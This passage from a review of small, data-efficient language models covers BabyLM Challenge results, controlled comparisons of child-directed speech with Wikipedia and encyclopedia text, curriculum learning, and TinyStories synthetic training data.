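| Strict-Small | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | GPT-BERT | 57.3 |
| Strict | Simple-Diffusion | 58.4 | GPT-BERT | 63.0 |
| Interaction (learning from a teacher) | BLM | 54.4 | SimPO | 54.1 |
| Multimodal (text and pictures) | BitMar | 49.0 | Flamingo | 55.8 |

Ordinary masked language modelling trains a model to fill in blanks chosen at random, so many of them are trivial, like the missing word in "at the end of ___ day". Lukas Edman and Alexander Fraser's adaptive masked language modelling (AMLM) tracks which tokens the model predicts poorly and blanks those out more often. This made the models better at inflecting invented words, among other things.

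Simple-Diffusion, by Kosmopoulou and others, is a diffusion model. It also learns by filling in blanks, but the share of hidden tokens varies widely during training. When most of a passage is hidden, the model has to reconstruct it from the few remaining words. After training, such a model can write text by starting with only blanks and filling in some at each step.

Simple-Diffusion won its track but scored 4.6 points below the best GPT-BERT baseline. It also did no better with 100 million words than AMLM did with 10 million. The best GPT-BERT baseline gained 5.7 points from the extra text, so the likely explanation is that a handful of teams, with one or two attempts each, did not find a recipe as good as the previous year's winner.

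The human-likeness prizes went to other models. MoEP, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, won it in the Strict-Small track with 31.5 points, against 19.8 for the best baseline. CLASS-IT, a model trained to follow instructions, won it in the Strict track. Human-likeness scores can change a lot for no obvious reason. A version of AMLM without the "decay" setting did almost as well on the language tasks as the winning version, with 58.0 points, but scored 26.7 on human-likeness, compared with 8.4 for the winning version.

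Charpentier and colleagues also found that, in the two text-only tracks, entries that used more computation no longer scored noticeably higher. The cap on passes probably explains part of this.

### 2026: the leading entries

The fourth round ended with a workshop in Budapest in October 2026. The scores below come from leaderboard standings on various dates before the workshop, and these standings do not determine the awards. The scores cannot be compared with those from 2025 because the organisers changed both the tests and the weighting.

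In the Strict-Small track, the leader on 8 September had an overall score of 42.25. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, explain how the overall score O comes about:

O = (7N + 2H) / 9

N is the average of seven language-task scores, and H is the average of two human-likeness scores. The leading model had N = 53.15 and H = 4.10. Another team had the highest N among the leading entries, 53.59, but its H of −3.72 lowered its overall score to 40.86. One of the two human-likeness scores measures whether a model learns words in the same order as children. The software sets this score to zero if the correlation is not statistically significant, so a small change in a model can change its overall score by a lot.

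The leading entry came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that did the research itself, from reading the literature to running the experiments. It shortened some of the training text and used the words it saved for other material. In a later stage, it hid more of the nearby clues to a missing word, so that the model had to use information from further back. This stage raised the overall score only slightly, from 42.02 to 42.25, but there is some evidence that the method caused the gain. The system used the method in two training runs that continued from the same parent model, and both resulting models beat one whose training continued in the ordinary way.

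Yang and colleagues list ten leading entries, whose BLiMP scores range from 67% to 73%. Their Global PIQA scores range from 36 to 41, where random guessing gives 37.5. This suggests that, after training on 10 million words, these models have learned a fair amount of grammar but, as far as this test can measure, almost nothing about how physical objects behave.

Grammar scores are higher in the Strict track. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a paper on a French entry, reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard in early May was 80.75%. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, report that their best model ranked sixth of 55 entries overall and third on the language tasks. They replaced some of the ordinary attention heads, which copy the content of earlier tokens, with heads that retrieve a description of how two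 tokens relate and an abstract label for the earlier one. Such a head can represent "this verb belongs to that plural noun" without also carrying over the noun's meaning.

They tested the idea in a large set of controlled runs on 10 million words. Models with relational heads beat matched ordinary transformers on BLiMP. The gains were largest for subject-verb agreement and for island effects, which are restrictions that rule out questions such as "What did Ana laugh because Tom dropped?". Increasing the share of relational heads brought no further improvement. These runs are better evidence about causes than the ranking, although they concern the smaller corpus and not the model trained on 100 million words that did so well.

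In the Multilingual track, the leader at the time of its submission was Qwenfant. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, give its average as 52.4, compared with 45.9 for the organisers' baseline. They also report what each change contributed on the public tasks:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 architecture, original text | 39.5 |
| Short examples joined into passages of 512 words | 45.8 |
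| Passages also shortened and translated | 48.5 |
| Model about four times as large | 49.3 |
| Single characters as tokens | 50.2 |

More than half of the improvement came from joining short examples. Many lines in the corpus are a single remark such as "Right", so a model cannot learn from them how one sentence relates to the next. Joining them lowered the zero-shot average for English from 57.8 to 55.4 but raised the average after fine-tuning from 29.1 to 41.0.

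The next step used another language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to cut each passage to 200 words or fewer and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. The shortened English takes up less than a third of its original space, so all three versions fit into the budget. The shortening removes fillers and repetition, but it sometimes assigns a remark to the wrong speaker. Edman and Fraser conclude that synthetic text can be as valuable as natural text or more so. The scores support this, but the text was selected by a model trained on an enormous amount of other text, so the result is weak evidence of what a learner could do with the original 100 million words alone.

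The larger model's results also show how easily small corpora lead to overfitting. Its English score on the fine-tuning tasks was 45.0 when Edman and Fraser used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, but fell to 21.7 when they fine-tuned all of its weights. Qwenfant's lead over the baseline shrank from 11.3 points on the public tasks to 6.5 when the average included the hidden tasks, so the public tasks alone would have overstated its advantage.

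*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate contest for Chinese, with 18 teams in its final ranking. A blank-filling model related to BERT won the language-understanding prize with 60.99 points, which fits the pattern in English, but a GPT-2 model came within a quarter of a point. The prize-winning model ranked sixth overall, behind at least two GPT-2 models. The advantage of blank-filling models may therefore depend on the language, or on which tests the organisers choose.

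### Why the order of the text matters so little

Curriculum learning trains a model on simple sentences before complicated ones, the order in which children hear them. It was a very common approach in 2023, though Warstadt and colleagues found it largely unsuccessful, and it was the most common approach in 2025. In both years, the best entries changed the training objective or the architecture instead.

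The rankings alone are weak evidence against curricula, because a popular idea attracts many quick attempts, often built on ordinary models. A GPT-BERT with a good curriculum might beat one without. Experiments that directly compare training orders are more informative, and they mostly find small effects. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) trained multilingual models on the same mixtures of languages, either shuffled or in a planned order. With half of the text in English, the shuffled version averaged 46.18 and the ordered one 46.06. With 60% in English, the shuffled version averaged 46.07 and the ordered one 45.37.

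One reason may be that the corpus has no clear progression from easy to hard text. *Do Syntactic Categories Help in Developmentally Motivated Curriculum Learning for Language Models?* found that the syntax in CHILDES does not differ strongly with the age of the child. Some curricula improved the prediction of reading times, but the main gains came from leaving out text whose syntax could not be categorised, which changes what the model reads rather than the order in which it reads.

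Other entries from 2025 support this explanation. One estimated how much each training example influenced the model's predictions. Another focused training on the text the model predicted least well. Charpentier and colleagues note that both did better than curricula designed by people, and that it mattered little whether training ran from easy to hard or hard to easy. Grouping examples with similar influence or difficulty did help.

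The ten passes probably weaken curricula further, since reordering the text adds no new information and the model reads everything several times in any order. Developers also usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of training, so a curriculum that saves the hardest text for last presents it when the model learns least. Changing the training objective, however, affects every sentence on every pass. Blank-filling can hide different words each time a sentence is repeated, and adaptive masking makes the blanks harder to fill as the model improves.

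There are some exceptions. In the 2025 entries that used a larger model to simplify text, models with fewer than 200 million parameters did benefit from training on the simplified versions first. Models above that size did better with simplified and original text mixed together. Another team trained models to predict several tokens at once and got better results by phasing this in gradually than by using it throughout. GPT-BERT uses 128-token passages for the first 60% of training, then 256-token passages and finally 512-token ones. These last two schedules make the task harder over time without sorting the text by difficulty.

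### Close to a 70-billion-parameter model on grammar, but not on understanding

In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues compared the entries with people and with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On BLiMP, some models in the Strict and Interaction tracks were comparable to Llama. On GLUE, every entry scored below both Llama and people.

The result on BLiMP is real but less surprising than it sounds. The learning curves of Zhang and colleagues show that most of the constructions in BLiMP are common enough to learn from 100 million words. The last few points are hard even for models trained on far more text, so a large model cannot get very far ahead. BLiMP also tests only grammar, so it doesn't measure most of what a model learns from the extra text.

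The contest's GLUE tasks depend more on meaning. They include answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, deciding whether two questions ask the same thing, and working out what a pronoun refers to. For example, a passage might say a shop "closes at noon on Sundays", and the question might be whether someone could buy bread there on Sunday evening. The grammar is easy, but the model needs to know that evening comes after noon and that people cannot buy things in a closed shop. Some of this knowledge appears in children's books and everyday talk, but much of it is too obvious for people to say often.

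The gap may also be partly due to shortcuts that models with little pretraining tend to learn during fine-tuning, such as treating any "not" as a sign that the answer is "no".

The GLUE comparison may slightly understate how well a child-scale model can be adapted to one narrow task. The organisers capped fine-tuning at 10,000 examples per task, which favours models that learned a lot in pretraining. A child-scale model could learn more of what the task requires from several hundred thousand labelled examples.

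## Controlled comparisons of child-directed speech with other text

To test whether child-directed speech is better training text than other text, such as an encyclopedia, researchers train the same model on different corpora with the same number of words. If everything else is equal, any difference in scores comes from the text. They cannot use BabyLM rankings for this comparison because the entries differ in so many ways.

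Keeping everything except the type of text equal is hard. Researchers usually build a new tokenizer from each corpus, so a word in the test may be one token for one model and three for another. Corpora with the same number of words can also contain different numbers of tokens, which gives one model more training. Document length matters because models process text in stretches of fixed length, and one stretch might hold part of an encyclopedia article or a string of unrelated remarks. The test itself may favour one corpus, for example by using words that caregivers rarely say.

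### BabyBERTa and the case for child-directed speech

Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021) trained BabyBERTa, a scaled-down RoBERTa, on 5 million words of American caregivers' speech from CHILDES. They tested it on Zorro, a set of minimal pairs similar to BLiMP but limited to a small vocabulary. BabyBERTa scored 80.5%. The original RoBERTa, with about 15 times as many parameters and 6,000 times as many words of training text, scored 81.0%.

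The near-tie depends on how the researchers scored the models. In standard BERT-type training, the model can see some of the tokens it has to predict, so it can copy them. Huebner and colleagues removed these easy cases when training BabyBERTa. They then scored each test sentence with no tokens hidden, which puts the original RoBERTa at a disadvantage because it has learned to copy what it sees. When they hid one token at a time instead, RoBERTa scored 90.2% and BabyBERTa 78.0%. A version of BabyBERTa trained with the easy cases scored 77.6% this way, so removing them barely improved its grammar.

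In the same paper, Huebner and colleagues also compared corpora, choosing test words that occurred about equally often in each. BabyBERTa averaged 77.2% after training on CHILDES and 73.0% after training on Wikipedia. Much of the difference came from questions, which make up at least 40% of the sentences in CHILDES and at most 1% of those in Wikipedia. The researchers had chosen the model's settings by how well it predicted other child-directed speech, which may have favoured CHILDES.

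Even in this experiment, CHILDES was not the best corpus. Training on news articles that professional writers had simplified for schoolchildren gave 79.0%. A mixture of CHILDES, simplified news and Wikipedia gave 83.8%, compared with 78.9% for the same amount of Wikipedia alone. These results are better evidence that variety and simple writing help than that caregivers' speech does.

One result did favour caregivers' speech specifically. Models trained on CHILDES before the simplified news scored 80.3%, while models trained in the opposite order scored 74.3%. When Wikipedia replaced CHILDES, the order made no significant difference. Huebner and colleagues suggested that language for young children might provide a scaffold for learning from harder text.

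### Invented conversations and the order of a childhood

Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, compared five corpora of about 29 million words each. One was TinyDialogues, a set of conversations they had GPT-4 write, each involving a child aged 2, 5, 10 or 15. Each prompt included words that children of that age know. They tested the models' grammar with Zorro and measured how well each model's word-similarity scores correlate with people's judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement.

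| Corpus | GPT-2, Zorro | GPT-2, word similarity | RoBERTa, Zorro | RoBERTa, word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.14 |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% | 0.34 |
| Film subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.20 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% | 0.30 |

CHILDES produced the worst word-similarity scores with both models, and with GPT-2 it was no better than Wikipedia for grammar. One likely reason is that it lacks variety, since about 90% of it comes from conversations with children aged two to five. Real transcripts also contain false starts and transcription errors, while the conversations GPT-4 wrote are tidy.

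The large lead of TinyDialogues with RoBERTa is less convincing. Feng and colleagues gave the model each synthetic conversation as a separate example but cut the other corpora into chunks of 512 tokens, so the format differed as well as the text. The other four RoBERTa scores are also close to the 59% that Huebner and colleagues got from a full-sized RoBERTa trained on only 5 million words, so those models may have trained badly.

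To test whether children's input forms a natural curriculum, Feng and colleagues sorted the CHILDES conversations by the child's age and divided them into five blocks. They trained GPT-2 on each block ten times before moving to the next. The model scored 75.6% on Zorro when training started with speech to the youngest children, 77.6% when it started with speech to the oldest, and 76.9% when the conversations were in random order. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. The scaffolding effect that Huebner and colleagues found may therefore depend on the switch from speech to simplified news rather than on the child's age.

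The order of utterances within a conversation mattered slightly more. Shuffling them lowered the Zorro scores of models trained on CHILDES by 1.0 point for GPT-2 and 2.4 points for RoBERTa, even though Zorro tests single sentences. Shuffling had little effect on models trained on TinyDialogues. The average utterance is about 4 words long in CHILDES and 13 in TinyDialogues, so a model probably depends more on the surrounding conversation to make sense of CHILDES. Feng and colleagues conclude that children learn efficiently because of how they learn, not because their caregivers provide better data.

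### Two experiments on agreement that disagree

*Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to French and German. It used 4.3 million words of CHILDES in English, 2.3 million in French and 3.8 million in German, and the same amount of Wikipedia text in each language. In English, the choice of corpus made no difference on BLiMP. On Zorro, GPT-2 scored 76% with CHILDES and 69% with Wikipedia, a gap again partly due to questions. RoBERTa scored 66% with CHILDES and 67% with Wikipedia.

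They also used CLAMS, a set of minimal pairs for subject-verb agreement in several languages. Binyamin and Sulem (2026), in *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, used the same test on models trained on 2.5 million tokens of English or French. The two studies got opposite results:

| Experiment | Model | Language | CHILDES | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-language study | GPT-2 | English | 60% | 71% |
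| | | French | 64% | 80% |
| | | German | 69% | 81% |
| | RoBERTa | English | 57% | 63% |
| | | French | 59% | 69% |
| | | German | 70% | 75% |
| French-English study | BabyBERTa | English | 59% | 50% |
| | | French | 60% | 51% |
| | RoBERTa | English | 54% | 53% |
| | | French | 62% | 53% |

The amount of text cannot explain this, because the French corpora were almost the same size in both studies. The Wikipedia models in the French-English study scored close to 50%, so they had learned almost nothing about agreement. Binyamin and Sulem trained their models with BabyBERTa's setup, which Huebner and colleagues had tuned on short utterances from CHILDES. Wikipedia sentences are four to six times as long, so the setup may not suit them. Padovani and colleagues' results therefore seem more informative about what a small model can learn from Wikipedia, though nobody has tested this explanation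 directly.

Padovani and colleagues also checked whether their result came from unfamiliar words. "Surgeon", for example, occurs only three times in their English CHILDES corpus, so a model might fail on a sentence about a surgeon without being bad at agreement. They built a new test in four steps:

1. They listed nouns and verbs that occur in both corpora.
2. They sorted these words into ten groups by frequency, once for each corpus.
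3. They picked one noun and one verb from every group, so that each test set had both common and rare words.
4. They made pairs in which only the noun changes, such as "The painter sleeps" and "The painters sleeps", and compared the probability of the verb alone.

GPT-2 still did better after training on Wikipedia than after training on CHILDES, even on the test set based on word frequencies in CHILDES. On that set, it scored 72% versus 63% in English, 86% versus 78% in French, and 83% versus 73% in German.

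They suspect that repetition is to blame. The English CHILDES corpus has about 5 different words for every 1,000 words of text, and Wikipedia has 26. A model can get a long way with repetitive text by memorising common phrases, so it has less need to learn a general rule. To look for signs of memorisation, the researchers calculated the model's margin on each simple pair:

ΔP = log P(verb | right noun) − log P(verb | wrong noun)

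They then measured how well word frequency explained the variation in this margin. Models that depended more on frequency tended to be less accurate, but the correlation was only −0.34 and not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Another possible cause is that caregivers sometimes break the agreement rule, as in "Mommy go now".

### Grammar from conversation, meaning from an encyclopedia

Binyamin and Sulem went beyond grammar by fine-tuning their models to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence implies another. These are BabyBERTa's English scores:

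| Task | CHILDES | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (CLAMS) | 58.8 | 50.3 |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 23.4 | 45.6 |
| Questions about the meaning of a sentence (QAMR) | 38.5 | 56.4 |
| Questions about who did what to whom (QA-SRL) | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another (XNLI) | 55.7 | 61.7 |

The researchers had expected CHILDES to suit the question tasks because its English data contains about 180,000 question-and-answer exchanges. But exchanges such as "Where's your shoe?" followed by "There it is!" give little practice in finding a fact in a paragraph. Wikipedia also had an unfair advantage on SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia. That advantage still matters in practice, because people who want a program to answer questions about documents usually have documents written for adults.

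A model trained on both corpora, with half as much text from each, scored 52.0 on QAMR, far above the model trained on CHILDES alone and a few points below the one trained on Wikipedia alone.

The study's results for bilingual training are less reliable. When BabyBERTa was trained on English and French together, Wikipedia overtook CHILDES on English agreement, by 63.1 to 53.9. With RoBERTa, the same two corpora were less than a point apart. Bilingual Wikipedia training also raised BabyBERTa's French score on XNLI from 37.9 to 61.7. However, XNLI has three possible answers, so 37.9 is barely better than guessing. RoBERTa scored 65.5 when trained on the same French text alone, and bilingual training added only 0.6 points. BabyBERTa's French-only run probably failed, in which case most of its 24-point gain is weak evidence about the effect of bilingual training.

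All of these comparisons between CHILDES and Wikipedia change both the audience and whether the text was spoken or written. *SLABERT Talk Pretty One Day* (2023) suggests that adult conversation would be a fairer comparison. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, made that comparison for verb meanings. They removed either syntax or word co-occurrence information from the training text and measured how much worse the models became at learning verbs. Removing syntax hurt in every case, but it hurt models trained on speech, whether to children or adults, less than models trained on writing. Some of the apparent benefits of child-directed speech may therefore come from conversation in general. The high grammar scores that Feng and colleagues got with film subtitles are consistent with this.

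### The BabyLM corpus against the 1911 Britannica

*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (Vaira, Chavales and Nugues, 2026) compares the 2026 BabyLM corpus with the 1911 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Most of the BabyLM corpus is not child-directed speech, so the comparison tests the mixture that contest entrants use. The researchers took samples of 10 million and 37 million words from each source to see whether any difference persisted with more text.

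The researchers trained ten pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same architecture and training procedure, but each was trained on a different corpus, with a tokenizer built from that corpus. Some were "teacher" models with 360 or 705 million parameters. Others were "students" with 58 million parameters, which learned either from the text alone or from both the text and the averaged predictions of two teachers trained on the same corpus, a method called distillation. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a different random seed, which changes the models' starting weights, among other things.

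The BabyLM corpus won all 20 comparisons on BLiMP, by 6 to 11 points. Britannica won 18 of 20 on Entity Tracking, the test that asks what is in each box after someone moves things around. These are the students' scores with the first seed:

| Words | Student | BLiMP, BabyLM | BLiMP, Britannica | Entity Tracking, BabyLM | Entity Tracking, Britannica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Text alone | 69.9 | 63.0 | 23.1 | 26.1 |
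| 10 million | Distilled | 71.8 | 64.7 | 14.8 | 37.1 |
| 37 million | Text alone | 74.6 | 64.7 | 16.7 | 22.2 |
| 37 million | Distilled | 76.3 | 66.0 | 17.1 | 21.8 |

On EWoK, every model scored close to the 50% expected by chance, between 49.8% and 51.9%. Training on 37 million words of encyclopedia text evidently did not give these models the everyday knowledge that EWoK tests. On COMPS, training on the BabyLM corpus produced scores about a point higher.

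Ten million words of BabyLM text produced 19.5 million tokens, compared with 14.2 million for Britannica, largely because the BabyLM corpus is made up of very short segments and the researchers marked the boundaries of each one. The BabyLM models therefore received more training. To check whether this explained the results, Vaira and colleagues retrained four of the 10-million-word BabyLM models and stopped each after as many updates as its Britannica counterpart had received. The BabyLM models still led on BLiMP by 5.5 to 7.5 points. On Entity Tracking, Britannica stayed ahead by 6 to 21 points in three of the four comparisons, but BabyLM led by 1.3 points in the fourth, which used the student trained on text alone. The control equalised the amount of training, but the BabyLM models still saw more distinct tokens.

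The grammar result is solid as a comparison of these two corpora, but the reason BabyLM text is better is less clear. Unlike Padovani and colleagues, Vaira and colleagues did not adjust the test for word frequency, and some of BLiMP's vocabulary is presumably rare in an encyclopedia from 1911. The variety of BabyLM's sources may also matter, since Padovani and colleagues found no difference on BLiMP between Wikipedia and CHILDES alone.

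The Entity Tracking result is much harder to interpret. Random guessing gives 20%, and several BabyLM models scored below that, so their errors must have been systematic. The distilled Britannica student's score dropped from 37.1 to 21.8 when it was trained on almost four times as much text. A real ability to track objects should not shrink with more training text. At 10 million words, distillation raised the Britannica student's score by 11 points and lowered the BabyLM student's by 8. The Britannica student also beat the combined predictions of its own two teachers by 12 points. These results look more like a change in crude habits than like a skill. Vaira and colleagues warn that the size of the effect depends heavily on the details of training.

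If some of the difference is real, it may come mostly from the continuity of the text rather than from anything particular to encyclopedias. The researchers treated every entry in the BabyLM release as a document and shuffled the documents before training. Half of these documents are five words long or shorter, while the average Britannica article has over 1,000 words. The BabyLM models were therefore trained on stretches of seven or eight unrelated remarks, where the previous sentence doesn't help predict the next one. Models trained on a version of the corpus with its conversations left intact might do better. Vaira and colleagues acknowledge that two corpora are too few to show whether style, continuity or something else is responsible.

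### Questions that children get right

Some researchers study the narrower problem of whether the words children hear are enough to teach a particular rule. A well-known example is the rule for turning a statement into a yes-or-no question, as when "The girl can leave" becomes "Can the girl leave?" The rule could be to move the first auxiliary (a verb such as "can" or "has") to the front, or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the same result for almost every question a child hears. They differ for "The girl who has finished can leave", where the right question is "Can the girl who has finished leave?" Children reliably choose the main-clause rule, even though they rarely hear sentences that show which one is right.

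*How poor is the stimulus?* tested whether neural networks learn to form questions from sentence structure rather than word order after training on 9.6 million words from CHILDES, excluding the children's own utterances. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, then checked which of six versions of a question each model assigned the highest probability. Two of the six followed sentence structure rather than word order. The transformers ranked one of these two highest 27% of the time and the LSTMs 26%, compared with 33% for random choice. The top-ranked version was most often one like "Has the girl who has finished leave?", which puts the wrong auxiliary at the front and drops the right one.

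The networks did well on many parts of Zorro, so their failure was not simply due to poor training. In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks directly on about 10,900 pairs of statements and questions from CHILDES. These networks also failed to learn the main-clause rule, and what they did learn depended on word order and particular words.

This experiment had no comparison corpus, so it does not show that CHILDES is worse than other text. According to Bazin and colleagues, a 2026 study by Xiulin Yang and others found that GPT-2 models trained on up to 50 million words did hardly better than chance at forming questions, whether the text was suitable for children or came from Wikipedia. The difficulty seems to come from how these networks learn from small amounts of text. Such questions are rare enough that errors in forming them would seldom spoil a simple story.

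### One child's eyes and ears

Children also see what people are talking about. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months, covering about 1% of his waking hours.

The network has two parts. One turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for the transcribed words. Training makes the two lists more similar when the frame and the words occurred together, and less similar when they did not. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the numbers for the word and for pictures of balls gradually become more similar. The network learns by association and has no built-in knowledge of what words are for.

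The network learned to match many of the child's everyday words to the right objects and could recognise some new examples of those objects. Brenden Lake, the senior author, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise meaningfully. That seems right for this task, which is much narrower than learning a language. The network connects words with visible objects, and recognising a ball requires no grammar, conversation or reasoning. Anna Mao, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, notes that the network also made mistakes and had trouble naming objects in unfamiliar scenes. Because the study involved only one child, we can't tell how much the result depends on his home and the way his family talked.

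The experiment shows that transcripts omit useful information. A text-only model learns almost nothing from "Look at that!", while a child can see what "that" is. However, models trained with pictures have not beaten the baselines in the BabyLM Challenge.

### Is there such a thing as a realistic corpus?

Bazin and colleagues make two criticisms of this research. The first is that nobody has agreed on what a developmentally plausible corpus should contain. Caregivers read books aloud, and children overhear adults and television, but researchers have no accepted proportions for these sources. Words from a television probably also affect a child differently from words that a parent says while pointing at something. The winners of the BabyLM Challenge show how much the mixtures vary:

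| Winning model | Transcribed speech, including subtitles | Child-directed speech |
|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT (2023) | 56% | 11% |
| GPT-BERT (2024) | 19% | 10% |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay (2025, Strict-Small) | 58% | 0% |
| Simple-Diffusion (2025, Strict) | 58% | 29% |

GPT-BERT's figures are low because its team replaced two thirds of the official corpus with educational web pages and synthetic textbooks. A model can therefore win a competition inspired by child development without reading any child-directed speech.

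Bazin and colleagues also object that child-directed speech has no consistent effect on grammar scores. They argue that if language models learned as children do, more realistic input should make a difference. They conclude that children either bring different expectations to the same words or use information that text leaves out, such as who is speaking.

The evidence is a little more favourable to child-appropriate text than the review suggests. The review lists a Zorro score of 61% for the GPT-2 models that Padovani and colleagues trained on CHILDES and on Wikipedia, but 61% is the BLiMP score. The Zorro scores were 76% for CHILDES and 69% for Wikipedia. The review's summary of the study by Xiulin Yang and others also shows a sizeable benefit. On a test of constructions that linguists consider hard to learn from children's input, GPT-2 scored 65% after training on 10 million words of a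 child-oriented mixture and 49% after the same amount of Wikipedia. With 50 million words, the scores were 69% and 57%. "No consistent benefit" is still a fair description, since which text does better depends on the test, the model and the language.

Padovani and colleagues give the best reply to the second criticism. They agree that child-directed speech does not generally improve syntax in models trained in the usual way, but point out that these models read a fixed transcript, whereas a child takes part in the conversation. A caregiver who hears "doggy" might answer "Yes, the doggy's sleeping", which is useful because it responds to what the child just said. A model that only reads the exchange cannot benefit in the same way. They therefore propose testing child-directed speech in models that learn by interacting. Their explanation is plausible, but so far it is mainly a reason to run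 new experiments.

Controlled comparisons can largely do without an agreed definition, because researchers can shuffle the utterances, remove the syntax or change the share of questions, and measure the effect of each change without knowing exactly what a typical child hears. A developer who just wants a capable small model doesn't need a realistic corpus either. The mixtures in the experiments by Huebner and by Feng are a better guide, since adding other kinds of text usually helped more than keeping to caregivers' speech.

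## Models trained on synthetic stories and textbooks

Researchers who find real child-directed speech too scarce or too messy can have a large language model write simple text instead. Eldan and Li (2023) did this at Microsoft Research in *TinyStories* to find out why small models wrote so badly. The smallest GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, rarely stayed coherent for more than a few words. Small models might have struggled because English itself is hard, or because ordinary training text covers so many subjects that they had no capacity left for the basics. Training them on text with normal grammar but very few subjects would help separate the two explanations.

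### Two million stories from 1,500 words

The main difficulty was variety. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce very similar stories when they get the same request over and over, even on settings that make their word choice more random. Eldan and Li therefore varied the request:

1. They collected about 1,500 basic words that a child of three or four would know, and sorted them into nouns, verbs and adjectives.
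2. For each story, a program picked one noun, one verb and one adjective at random.
3. The program also picked random features from a list that included dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending and a moral.
4. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a short story that met all these requirements in words a three-year-old would probably understand.

If the 1,500 words were split evenly among verbs, nouns and adjectives, there would be 125 million ways to pick one of each. One request combined "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" with a bad ending. GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house before a thunderstorm brings the roof down on the decorations.

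*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) reports that TinyStories contains 2,141,709 stories and about 470 million training tokens. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 175 words per story. That makes about 375 million words in total, nearly four times the 100 million words of a childhood, even though the content suits a preschooler. The teacher models also strayed from their list of 1,500 words. Wu and Papyan found 29,233 different tokens in the corpus, far more than capital letters and word endings could account for.

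### What models with 1 to 33 million parameters can write

Eldan and Li trained GPT-style models of many sizes, each in at most 30 hours on a single graphics processor. They wrote about 50 story openings by hand, most of which ended mid-sentence, and had each model complete every opening ten times. GPT-4 then graded each completion as if a pupil had written it, giving marks out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening.

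| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 8 layers | 1 million | 6.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| TinyStories, 8 layers | 2.5 million | 7.2 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| TinyStories, 8 layers | 8.3 million | 7.7 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| TinyStories, 8 layers | 28 million | 8.3 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| TinyStories, 4 layers | 33 million | 8.4 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 6.4 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
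| GPT-4 | Not public | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.9 |

The parameter counts for the TinyStories models somewhat understate their size. Finke and colleagues point out that the 33-million figure leaves out the table that turns tokens into numbers, and that the model has 68 million parameters with the table included.

As the models grew, grammar improved before consistency and creativity. The smallest model already wrote mostly grammatical sentences, but they were often inconsistent with the rest of the story. Consistency improved sharply between 1 million and 2.5 million parameters. Even the largest models were still well below GPT-4's level in creativity. During training, grammar scores also levelled off before consistency and creativity scores.

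Width and depth affected different abilities. A model with a single wide layer got a few facts right but failed every test of keeping track of context, such as which pocket held the candy. A narrow model with eight layers got no facts right but passed several of these tests.

Eldan and Li also compared their models' completions with those of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In one opening, Jane makes a face after tasting Tom's soup. In the 28-million-parameter model's continuation, the soup was too bitter for her, and Tom fetched bread and cheese instead. In GPT-2 XL's continuation, Tom scolded her that soup "has to be fresh like your daughter". After an opening about a sad pumpkin that could talk, GPT-2 XL's text drifted into something like an interview with an athlete.

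Results were more mixed on single facts and simple inferences. In one prompt, Lily asks her mother for a dog, her mother refuses, and the text ends with "so instead she asked". The models with 28 million and 33 million parameters continued with "her dad for a cat", while GPT-2 XL gave her a Chihuahua. On a prompt about which language people speak in France, the 33-million-parameter model and GPT-2 XL produced "French", and the 28-million-parameter model produced "English". The 33-million-parameter model also had a boy greet his mother right after a prompt in which only his father was at home. The 2.5-million-parameter model did not make this mistake.

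These results support the idea that very small models struggle with breadth of subject matter rather than with English itself. They don't show that the small models are better than GPT-2 XL in general, because every opening was in the style of the TinyStories corpus. The small models were trained only on such stories, which presumably made up a tiny part of GPT-2 XL's training data. GPT-2 XL would probably continue a news article better than the small models would.

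GPT-4's grading has a similar bias. Unlike BLiMP and GLUE, it can assess a whole story, but GPT-4 also wrote some of the training stories. A model may therefore get higher marks just for imitating GPT-4's style.

The models could also have been copying from their training stories. To check, Eldan and Li cut off 100 of these stories about 40% of the way through and had the models finish them. The new endings were mostly very different from the originals, and most of their four- and five-word sequences appeared nowhere in the corpus. Eldan and Li could not rule out subtler copying, in which a model reuses a familiar plot with new details. This is quite likely, since so many stories in the corpus follow the same pattern.

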